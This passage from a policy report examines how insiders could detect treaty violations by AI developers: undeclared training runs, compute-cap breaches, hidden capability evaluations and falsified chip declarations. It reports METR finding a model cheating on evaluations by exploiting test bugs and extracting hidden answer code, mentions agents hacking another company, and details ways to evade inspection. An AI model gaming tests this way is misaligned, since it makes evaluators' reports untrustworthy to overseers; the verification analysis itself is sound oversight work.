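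The training team's on-call engineers see the run itself. Their logs record the number of steps completed, the amount of data processed and how well the model is learning. When the run stops, they decide whether to restart it and from which checkpoint. They know it is a training run, and they can work out how much compute it has used.

How much information these teams share varies. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, observes that the people who run AI jobs work in small teams far removed from both the building staff and the IT operations staff. This separation can easily leave building staff unaware of whose job is running, even when nobody intends it. On Lablup's cluster, by contrast, five organizations, including the model's developer, the chipmaker and the storage supplier, shared one monitoring system. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared when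 about 60 servers ran together but not in tests on two to four servers. Lablup argues that no single team could have found it alone, though it sells software for such work and has an interest in that conclusion. If Lablup is right, a company that compartmentalizes its engineers to hide a run will also find it harder to keep the run going.

### What repair tickets reveal

Repair work is the most plentiful trace that a large run leaves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, records 466 interruptions to training in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. The cluster had up to 16,384 chips. Scaled to the 100,000 in the reference case, that gives

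419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day,

or about 4,100 over the 87 days.

Some newer figures are higher and others are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 chips.

| Source | Chips | Rate scaled to 100,000 chips | Total over 87 days |
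|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 | 47 a day | 4,100 |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | About 32,000 | 29 a day, assuming eight chips per server | 2,500 |
| Lablup | 504 | 61 a day | 5,300 |

The Lablup rate is the least certain because it comes from only 17 events, some of which did not stop a job. Each B200 also counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so a cluster of the same capacity would need fewer chips and have fewer failures. All three rates are still of the same order as an estimate quoted in *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software. According to that estimate, a cluster with 100,000 chips would probably have its first failure in under half an hour if each link between a server and the network lasted five years on average.

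A repair technician would see fewer tickets than there are interruptions. About 78% of Meta's unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, and applying that share to the reference case leaves 37 a day. Many of those need only a restart or a reset from a keyboard. One bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

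If a technician nevertheless recorded every fault, the record would show that a particular hall had been heavily used from March to June. It would not show that the work was training, because hardware also fails in large inference systems, a problem that *ReviveMoE* (2026) addresses. It also would not give a reliable count of the chips, because 47 interruptions a day would imply about 160,000 chips at the lowest rate in the table and about 77,000 at the highest.

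The fault record, like the electricity bill, would not help engineers detect a breach of the compute cap, because faults would continue at about the same rate after day 29 even if the chips had switched to a permitted job.

Tickets are more informative when combined with changes in power demand. When one chip fails in a synchronized training run, the whole job typically stops, and power demand falls in every hall that takes part. In an inference service, a failed chip would normally take down only the copy of the model that uses it. A technician who noticed that power demand fell across the entire site whenever a single card failed would have good evidence of one large synchronized job. If the job were synchronized across 20 sites, about 19 out of 20 pauses at each site would have no local cause, which might puzzle a power technician enough to remember them. Methods that let a job continue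 without its failed machines would remove this clue.

Failures also determine how many people have to know about the run. At 47 interruptions a day, somebody has to deal with one about every half hour, so no company could leave the job to one or two trusted engineers unless it automated the restarts. Lablup's software automatically retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, but only 4 of 12 such sequences ended with the job running again, and people had to deal with the other eight. Some faults also take long to investigate, as with the numerical errors in the 32,000-chip job, where investigations lasted from several hours to several days.

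### Noticing an undeclared run

An undeclared run violates the treaty from its first hour. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips secretly train a model for six weeks. At 40% utilization, they perform about 2.9×10^25 FLOP, well under a cap of 10^26, so the run is a violation only because the inspectorate does not know about it.

The first evidence would appear when the training run starts. Scher and Thiergart describe many idle chips starting work together, with a simultaneous jump in energy use, network traffic and memory use. They add that an operator could easily disguise this by adding servers to the job a few at a time. During the run, electricians can see power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, network engineers can see bursts of traffic, and storage engineers can see a new checkpoint every few hours. The cluster operator can see a single job holding 20,000 chips where there used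 to be many separate copies of a service.

All of these people would have the access needed to spot a violation and, with some training, the understanding. Most would lack a baseline, because they have never seen what the company declared. An inspectorate could easily fix this by requiring each site to display a list of its declared runs. To be useful to engineers, each entry would have to include details they see on their own screens: the cluster, the number of chips, the start and end dates, and the job's name in the scheduler. Companies might object that the list reveals their plans to competitors. A version showing only dates and numbers of chips would reveal less and still let engineers spot a job that matched no entry.

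The list would help some workers more than others. At a site with no declared training, a power technician who saw the rhythm could recognize a discrepancy. At a site with one declared run, the same technician would expect the rhythm, even if a second, undeclared run was adding to it. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their method, since a meter does not show which run a rhythm belongs to or how large that run is where some training is permitted. A cluster operator can tell the two runs apart because the scheduler shows them as separate jobs.

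Insiders could also expose tampering with the inspectorate's measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during declared work, such as inference, and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. However, it needs recordings that contain only declared work. When he mixed 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the system missed all training of one hidden type and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

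A company could run an extra training job while inspectors were making their calibration recordings, and inspectors might never detect it from the instruments alone. The engineer who started the job would know about it, and a cluster operator might find it in the scheduler's record for the half hour of the recordings. Inspectors should therefore ask cluster operators in interviews exactly what was running on the day of the calibration.

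### Who could notice day 29

A breached cap is harder to see because the rhythm, traffic, checkpoints and faults continue unchanged after day 29. Somebody has to add up the compute to know that the run has passed 10^26 FLOP.

The training team can do this from its log. A common approximation is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model processes. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would therefore take

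6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^26 FLOP,

which is the total in the reference case. It would pass the cap at about 16.7 trillion tokens. An on-call engineer who knows the model's size needs only the token counter to recognize that moment. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count, so an engineer who used the full number would overestimate the total.

Everyone else would have to estimate the run's total compute from the number of chips, the time and the utilization, and the dashboard's utilization figure can be badly misleading. The "GPU utilization" on most screens is the share of a chip's processing units that are active, and Smolaks notes that it can read 100% while the chip does no computation. The reference case uses a different measure of utilization, which he puts at 35% to 45% even for well-optimized models. A technician who took a 100%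 reading at face value would calculate that the run passed the cap on day 12, when the true total at 40% utilization was 4×10^25, and would report a violation that had not happened.

A careful cluster operator could avoid this mistake by calculating a range of dates on which the run might pass the cap. At 45% utilization with no interruptions, it passes the cap on day 26. At 35% utilization, with the chips working only 80% of the time, it passes on day 41. The 80% figure is the average for training servers according to Smolaks, and it is cautious, since the 32,000-chip job achieved 95% to 97% effective training time. Before day 26, the operator has no grounds for a report. Between days 26 and 41, they can only suspect a breach. After day 41, the case strengthens every day, because the run could still be under the cap only if it were implausibly inefficient. Its average utilization would have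 to be below 19% by day 60 and below 13% by day 87.

So in the reference case, the scheduler's operator could expose the breach without seeing the training log, though about two weeks late. This works only because the company exceeded the cap by so much. If it had stopped at 1.2×10^26 FLOP, on day 35, only people with the log could have known about the breach.

| Job | Could they notice an undeclared run, given a list of declared runs? | Could they notice that the reference run had passed the cap? |
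|---|---|---|
| Power technician | Yes, if meters are fast and the site has no declared training | No |
| Cooling technician | Only if the hall should be idle | No |
| Repair technician | Only if the hall should be idle, or if whole-site pauses follow single faults | No |
| Network engineer | Yes | From about day 41, if they can show that one job used all the chips throughout |
| Storage engineer | Yes, from the checkpoints | Only with the number of chips or tokens as well |
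| Cluster operator | Yes | From about day 41 |
| On-call training engineer | Yes | On day 29 |

The scheduler's records may be hard to read as a single run, though the answers for the scheduler assume otherwise. After each interruption the job restarts from a checkpoint, and some schedulers would list the restart as a new job. Lablup counted 224 multi-server training sessions in 73 days on its one cluster. With 47 interruptions a day, the reference run could appear as about 1,400 entries by day 29, most lasting half an hour. Someone would have to recognize that the entries belonged together and add them up.

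The date of a breach also depends on whether the agreement counts work repeated after a restart. When a run goes back to its last checkpoint, the chips redo the work done since then. If the agreement counts every operation, the run reaches the cap sooner than a log of successful steps would show. With 3% to 5% of the time lost, the difference could be a day or so. A witness who reports a breach on exactly day 29 may therefore be wrong under the agreement's definition even if the arithmetic is correct.

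### Permitted runs that add up

A company could also split its training into runs that each stay below the cap. Suppose it declares four runs of 7.5×10^25 FLOP, each taking about 22 days on the 100,000 chips, and each after the first starting from the model the previous one produced. Every run is below 10^26 FLOP and every declaration accurately describes its own run, but the final model has taken 3×10^26 FLOP to train.

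Whether splitting one model's training into four declared jobs breaks the agreement depends on how the agreement defines a run. If it counts all the compute that went into a model, an insider would have to know that the four jobs were connected to recognize the violation. A cluster operator who compared the scheduler with the list of declared runs would find a match for each job. An on-call engineer who joined for the third job would see a token counter that started at zero.

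The people who handle a run's starting checkpoint are best placed to see that it continues an earlier run. Whoever configures the second run has to specify which checkpoint to load, so that person knows it is not starting from scratch. A storage engineer might also notice the new run reading the old run's final checkpoint. If each declaration had to name the starting checkpoint, both could compare the declaration with what they had seen. Rahman and Tajdari mention a further variant, in which a developer divides training among several cloud providers to stay under a reporting threshold. Each provider's engineers would then see only their own part of the training.

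Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to add up even within one job. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and a developer can do it on separate chips that never carry out a training step. Those chips would probably look like part of an ordinary service to a power technician or a network engineer. Kimpson's system detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, but this is only partly reassuring because the training and inference took place on the same chip.

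The split also affects the compute count. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter and token in the approximation above, about 2 go to producing an output and 4 to working out the adjustments, in line with the two-to-one ratio that Rahman and Tajdari give. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length for each one it learns from. Writing them takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token it learns from, and learning takes another 6. A log that covers only the learning would then record 6 of every 26 FLOP, or 23% of the compute. If the log recorded a total of 6×10^25 FLOP, an on-call engineer would believe the run was comfortably below the cap, but the true total, including the answers, would be 2.6×10^26. The researcher who chose the number of answers could correct the engineer's figure, but might never have seen the declaration.

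## Concealed capability results: what researchers and evaluation staff can see

A developer can keep every training run under the compute cap and still hide what the finished model can do. Electricians and cluster operators could do little to expose this, because a test of a dangerous ability looks to them like any other inference job. The likely witnesses are the people who plan, run and write up capability evaluations. There are far fewer of them than there are people who keep a large cluster running, and they work mostly with text and numbers that someone else can edit.

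In the earlier example of the concealed pathogen test, suppose the agreement requires developers to report the highest score any version of a model reaches, and forbids releasing a model that scores 60% or more. A new model scores 41% in March and, after further training, 68% in June. The developer reports only the March score to the inspectorate.

### From choosing the test to approving the release

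Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The table shows how a large developer might divide the work. Companies organize it differently, and one person may handle several steps.

| Step | Who handles it | Records that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Head of evaluations, specialists in the danger concerned | Test plan, messages about rejected tests |
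| Preparing the model to do its best | Researchers who adjust models after the main training, engineers who connect tools | Identifier of the model version, prompts, settings |
| Running the test | Evaluation engineers | Transcripts, job log |
| Scoring | Engineers who maintain scoring software, or specialists who grade by hand | Score for each attempt, grading rules, list of excluded attempts |
| Interpreting | Evaluation researchers, specialists | Analysis files, comparisons with people and older models |
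| Writing up | Head of evaluations, legal and communications staff | Drafts, comments |
| Approving release | Safety committee, executives | Recommendation, minutes |

The way a model is prepared for a test can greatly change its score, even if nobody alters the recorded results. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a pathogen test even if it is capable of answering correctly, so evaluators try to obtain a version without those restrictions. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026).

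The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any problem in the test on each independent attempt. With one attempt per problem it scores about 10%. If evaluators allow ten attempts and count a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the score is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%,

which is over the limit in the example. Neither figure is false, but the higher one better describes what a patient user could achieve. Whoever chose the settings knows this, and the settings file records the choice.

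Developers also test, fix and retest a model before deciding whether to release it, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR. In the example, the developer might respond to the June result by teaching the model to refuse questions about pathogens, then record 12% in July. An evaluator who left in June and later saw a declaration of 12% would suspect a lie. The declaration would be true if the agreement covered only the released version, but in the example it is a violation because the developer has to report the highest score of any version.

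The most revealing records may be informal. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, former OpenAI employee Calvin French-Owen wrote that the company ran on the messaging service Slack and that he received perhaps ten emails while he worked there. At such a company, staff would probably use Slack to argue about whether to leave out the June test. A draft declaration that still contained the 68% would be stronger evidence, because it would show that somebody had removed the figure.

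Few employees see every step of a risk assessment. By 2025 OpenAI had divided its work on catastrophic risks among teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, with a Safety Advisory Group responsible for governance, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Someone who ran a test might never learn what the advisory group had read about it, but could compare what they saw with the risk assessment process OpenAI describes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

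### Five ways to conceal a result

The developer could hide the June result by reporting a false figure, leaving out the true one, testing a weaker version or never running the test. It could also report honestly on one model and not declare a stronger one. For each case, the table lists the smallest group that would have to know. It also shows how the four tests apply to a member of that group, or a colleague nearby, who is unlikely to have ordered the concealment.

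| Form | Smallest group that must know | Likely witness | Access | Understanding | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure reported | Whoever saw the true score and wrote the declaration, possibly one person | Evaluator who ran the test | Yes | Yes | Only if they read the declaration | Transcripts, scores |
| True figure left out | Whoever ran the test and whoever chose what to report | Evaluator who ran the test | Yes | Yes | Only if they know the declaration and the reporting rule | Transcripts, test plan, drafts |
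| Weaker version tested | Whoever selected the version | Engineer who set it up | Yes | Only if they know of a stronger version | Only if the declaration identifies the version | Version identifiers, settings |
| Test never run | The manager who decided | Specialist who asked for the test | To the refusal | Yes | Only if they know that the test was compulsory | The request and reply, if written |
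| Stronger internal model undeclared | People who trained it and people who use it | Employee who uses it | Yes | That it is better, but not by how much | Only if they know which models the company declared | The model's name, saved outputs |

A false figure is the easiest of these to disprove. If the company reports 48% when the test gave 68%, an inspector can rescore the transcripts or repeat the test. Baker and colleagues think much of the work of checking such claims is identifying the model, data and code that a developer used, so that others can run tests on them. The evaluator who ran the June test would recognize the lie on seeing the declaration, but the company can prevent this by not circulating the declaration.

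Leaving out a result is harder to recognize as wrongdoing because companies often have good reasons to do it. The test may have contained a bug, or the job may have crashed halfway. An evaluator would have to know why colleagues had excluded the June test before alleging concealment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists advance registration of research plans among 28 possible verification methods. An agreement could apply the same idea to tests. The register would then have a June entry with no result, and the inspectorate could ask about it without waiting for a witness.

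A laboratory could conceal a model's capabilities by testing a weaker version in its place, and very few people would need to know. For example, an engineer could load the March model under the June model's name, and everyone who runs, scores and interprets the test would then report honestly on the wrong model. The inspectorate could detect the switch by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the tested and released models. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

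A mismatch between versions can also have an innocent cause. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Early access presumably gives assessors more time, but results from early versions may understate what the finished model can do. A declaration should therefore state which version was tested for each score.

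If nobody runs the June test, there is no result to leak. The only evidence the specialist who asked for it has may be a two-line refusal, and the manager may have refused for lack of time or money. If the agreement lists compulsory tests, the inspectorate hardly needs the specialist's testimony, because it would notice the missing result in the company's filing. If the agreement lets developers choose which tests to run, skipping one may not be a violation.

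Hiding a stronger internal model involves the most people, since a company gains little from a model that its staff don't use. Daily users may also learn things that evaluators have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. The company paused access to the model. But an engineer who finds an internal model much better at writing code can't infer that it would score 68% on a pathogen test, and may assume that the company has declared it. A list of declared models, open to all staff, would let the engineer check whether it has been declared.

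For the first four forms, a careful company might need to trust only one to five people. If five people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 5%. Automation could shrink the group further. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research and development by the time an agreement takes effect. If those systems also run and score the tests, the manager who receives the result may be the only person who has seen it.

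### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

People who have read every transcript may still disagree about whether a declaration conceals anything. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

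METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

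| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work, since it didn't. But a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case this method understates its ability. Counting cheating as success can overstate it, although someone worried about hacking could reply that finding the exploit is the skill they want to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids this dispute, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval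 is almost 900 times the lower end. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had given a range of 75 to 350 minutes, where the upper end is less than five times the lower.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The largest estimate would therefore probably have misled an inspectorate more than the smallest.

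Suppose a treaty required developers to declare every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, and a company reported only a figure of 11.3 hours. One of its evaluators would have discarded the cheating attempts, which gives 71 hours, and believes the company hid that result. A colleague believes the company followed the standard method. Both saw the same runs and understand them, but they lack a baseline because the treaty did not say how to score cheating.

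To show that the declaration was misleading, the first evaluator would need to know which scoring rule the company used before it saw the results. If the company had always counted cheating as failure, 11.3 hours is consistent with its past practice. If it had discarded cheating attempts for earlier models and changed the rule only after seeing 71 hours, the change suggests intent to mislead, and dated drafts or messages could establish the order of events. The evaluator would also need the declaration itself and the transcripts, with the cheating attempts marked so that an inspector could apply all three scoring rules. METR published all three estimates and explained the rule behind each, and a company that did the same could hardly be accused of concealment.

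That file should also include the test's instructions. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. An engineer could therefore reword the instructions to encourage cheating, which would lower the estimate under the standard method without changing the scoring rule. Colleagues could detect the change only if they had the earlier wording or remembered it.

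An evaluator can dispute the conclusion a developer draws from its evidence without suspecting anyone of hiding a result. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. METR thought the survey results on model use that the report cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

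Deeper access does not always settle such questions either. METR's staff saw a good deal of confidential evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. An inspectorate that receives conflicting accounts from two insiders should therefore not assume that one of them is lying.

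### Insiders who contested a developer's account

In 2025 a research group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's newly published Pangu Pro MoE model with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the correlation between their parameters was 0.927, whereas comparisons of similar models usually give no more than 0.7. An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei also alleged on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken competitors' trained models, first Qwen 2.5 and later DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as its own progress.

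The author could describe the rivalry between the company's teams in detail, but one of the most damaging allegations, that the team had deliberately removed traces of Qwen, came from colleagues. Huawei acknowledged referring to open-source implementations and called this common practice. The author's identity and the allegation of deliberate copying remain unconfirmed.

The Pangu allegations concerned a model's origin, not a test result, but they show what makes an anonymous report checkable. Huawei had published the model, so outsiders could measure the correlation without trusting the author. They still depended on the insider to learn who had copied what and whether managers knew. Outsiders would usually be unable to check an allegation of a concealed capability result this way, because the stronger model would still be on the company's own servers.

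Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three said they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

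OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. No one has independently confirmed either side's account of the reasons, and the published dispute does not concern a hidden test result.

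Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI bears on how insiders and evaluators could work together. He had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that OpenAI maintained the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. If the same conversation can count as a duty or as a leak, an employee needs permission to disclose information and a record of what they disclosed, and self-deleting messages leave neither the employee nor the company with proof.

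These disputes have not yet produced a confirmed case of staff exposing a concealed capability result. The Pangu author's identity has not been confirmed, although the account had some outside corroboration. The OpenAI researchers, who are known by name, have published no document that would settle the argument.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can compare findings across companies, and their careers don't depend on the developer they are evaluating. What they can observe depends on the terms each developer grants, which vary widely.

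The testers with the least access receive little more than the model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send requests to a model without holding its files. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was one of the bodies OpenAI had worked with on key risks.

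A tester with API access can catch a false figure by repeating the test. It cannot independently confirm that the model it is testing is the one the developer will release, though it could compare the two models' answers after the release. It also cannot test a model that the developer never mentions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI partly addressed this problem by letting METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, but a company could still submit its second-best model without disclosing that it has a better one.

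METR has much closer access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

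With access like that, evaluators could look for an unreported June test, check which version it used and ask about stronger models, but they might not be free to tell others what they found. For its October assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed them. METR was free to disclose that this had happened. In an earlier review, METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and assessed the company's redactions (METR 2026). Comparing the two versions of a report shows what the company withheld from the public, but not results that its staff never included.

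SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would be the natural evaluator for the pathogen test. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But Reuters reports that it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The specialists most likely to understand a concealed biology result are therefore less likely to see it than METR is. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

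OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at the company studying whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of internal tests for behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internals during training.

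All four projects concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. None reviews dangerous biological abilities, so an assessor could work in OpenAI's office for months without any reason to see a model's score on a pathogen test. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavorable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

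Limits on whom assessors can talk to matter as much as limits on which files they can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor has access to the internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

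Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. If an approved employee mentioned the June test, Apollo would have to find the result itself or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the result. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly. An inspectorate would then know that there was something to look for, but not what it was.

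The next table compares what each group would probably notice. Its entries are inferences from the published terms. They assume that everyone tries to find the truth and that the model does not deliberately underperform.

| Form | Developer's evaluation staff | Outside tester with API access | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure reported | Notice if they see the declaration | Notice by repeating the test | Notice | Miss unless the test is in scope |
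| True figure left out | Notice if they know the reporting rule | Miss the omission, but may discover the ability | Probably notice | Miss unless the test is in scope |
| Weaker version tested | Miss if the label is false | Miss before release | Notice if they check version records | Notice only for agreed models |
| Test never run | Notice if they asked for it | Notice only if they know which tests were compulsory and see the results | Probably notice | Miss unless the test is in scope |
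| Stronger internal model undeclared | Notice if they use it | Miss | Probably notice, unless it is on a separate system | Miss if it is not an agreed model |

Developers choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An inspectorate could rely on confidential reports from evaluators instead of published ones, but the agreement would have to explicitly override such contracts.

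METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let evaluators learn what staff know. But Reuters reports that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would have the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. If that observation is constant, an engineer who knows that a file is missing might never tell an evaluator, even one with access to all the other files.

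Scher proposes two measures that could help. An inspectorate could station its own auditors inside developers full time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. It could also require periodic statements of compliance from several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions. Scher designed both measures for restrictions on research, but employees could also sign a statement listing every test, its result and every model stronger than the declared one. They would have to read the declaration before signing, which would give them the baseline most insiders lack. A company could still pick five people who had never heard of the June test, so the inspectorate should choose the signatories itself, starting with those who prepared the model and those who use it every day.

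## Falsified declarations: what finance, procurement and compliance staff can see

A developer can keep a model test within the company, but it has to involve outsiders to acquire 100,000 chips. Its staff have to order the chips, pay for them, insure them and supply them with power, and most of these steps leave a record of roughly how many chips there are. If the company declares only 60,000, its records won't match the declaration. The employees who keep those records could expose the lie, but few of them would also see the declaration.

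### How a company would assemble its declaration

No inspectorate has yet designed a form for declaring chips, but if the process resembled financial reporting, a compliance officer would ask several departments for figures as of a given date. Fixed-asset accountants, who keep the list of equipment the company owns, would supply the number and type of chips. Data-center managers would report how many chips are at each site and how much power they use, and procurement staff would report how many are on order. Lawyers would list the subsidiaries and leased sites that the declaration has to cover. The compliance officer would add up the figures, and a senior executive would sign the declaration.

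A company can declare a false total only by falsifying its records or by misreporting what they show, for example by leaving out a site. It needs the help of the accountant who keeps the equipment list to falsify that list, but it may need only the compliance officer and the executive who signs the declaration to change the total afterwards. In that case, the list would still show 100,000 chips, and the accountant would recognize the lie on seeing the declaration.

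A discrepancy can also be an honest mistake. Suppose a newer chip performs 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. A company with 40,000 of them has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a clerk who enters "40,000" in a box asking for H100-equivalents has understated the company's capacity by 60%. An accountant would need to know which unit the form uses before alleging fraud. What follows assumes that all the chips are H100s.

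### Ten records of the same chips

Scher and colleagues give a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents. At that price, the company's 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion. The table shows where the chips typically appear in company records, though practice varies.

| Record | Who handles it | Number of chips | Type | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Procurement officer | Number ordered | Yes | Delivery address |
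| Delivery receipt | Receiving clerk | Number that arrived | Usually | Yes |
| Invoice | Accounts-payable clerk | Number billed | Usually | Sometimes |
| Fixed-asset register, with serial numbers | Fixed-asset accountant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff keep it up to date |
| Depreciation schedule | Financial reporting staff | Only an estimate from the cost | Broad category | Rarely |
| Maintenance contract | Data-center operations manager | Number covered | Yes | Yes |
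| Insurance policy | Risk manager | Only an estimate from the insured value | Broad category | Yes |
| Lease | Property manager, lawyer | No, but it may state the maximum power | No | Yes |
| Cloud commitment | Procurement officer | Sometimes, otherwise a sum of money | Often | Region |
| Electricity bill | Accounts-payable clerk, energy manager | Only an estimate from the power used | No | Yes |

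Orders and invoices often count servers, so a clerk who pays for 12,500 of them has to know that each holds eight chips to compare the purchase with a declared number of chips. An order for 100,000 chips does not contradict a declaration of 60,000 if the other 40,000 have yet to arrive. Delivery receipts show how many have arrived, and the people who handle the shipments see the same goods.

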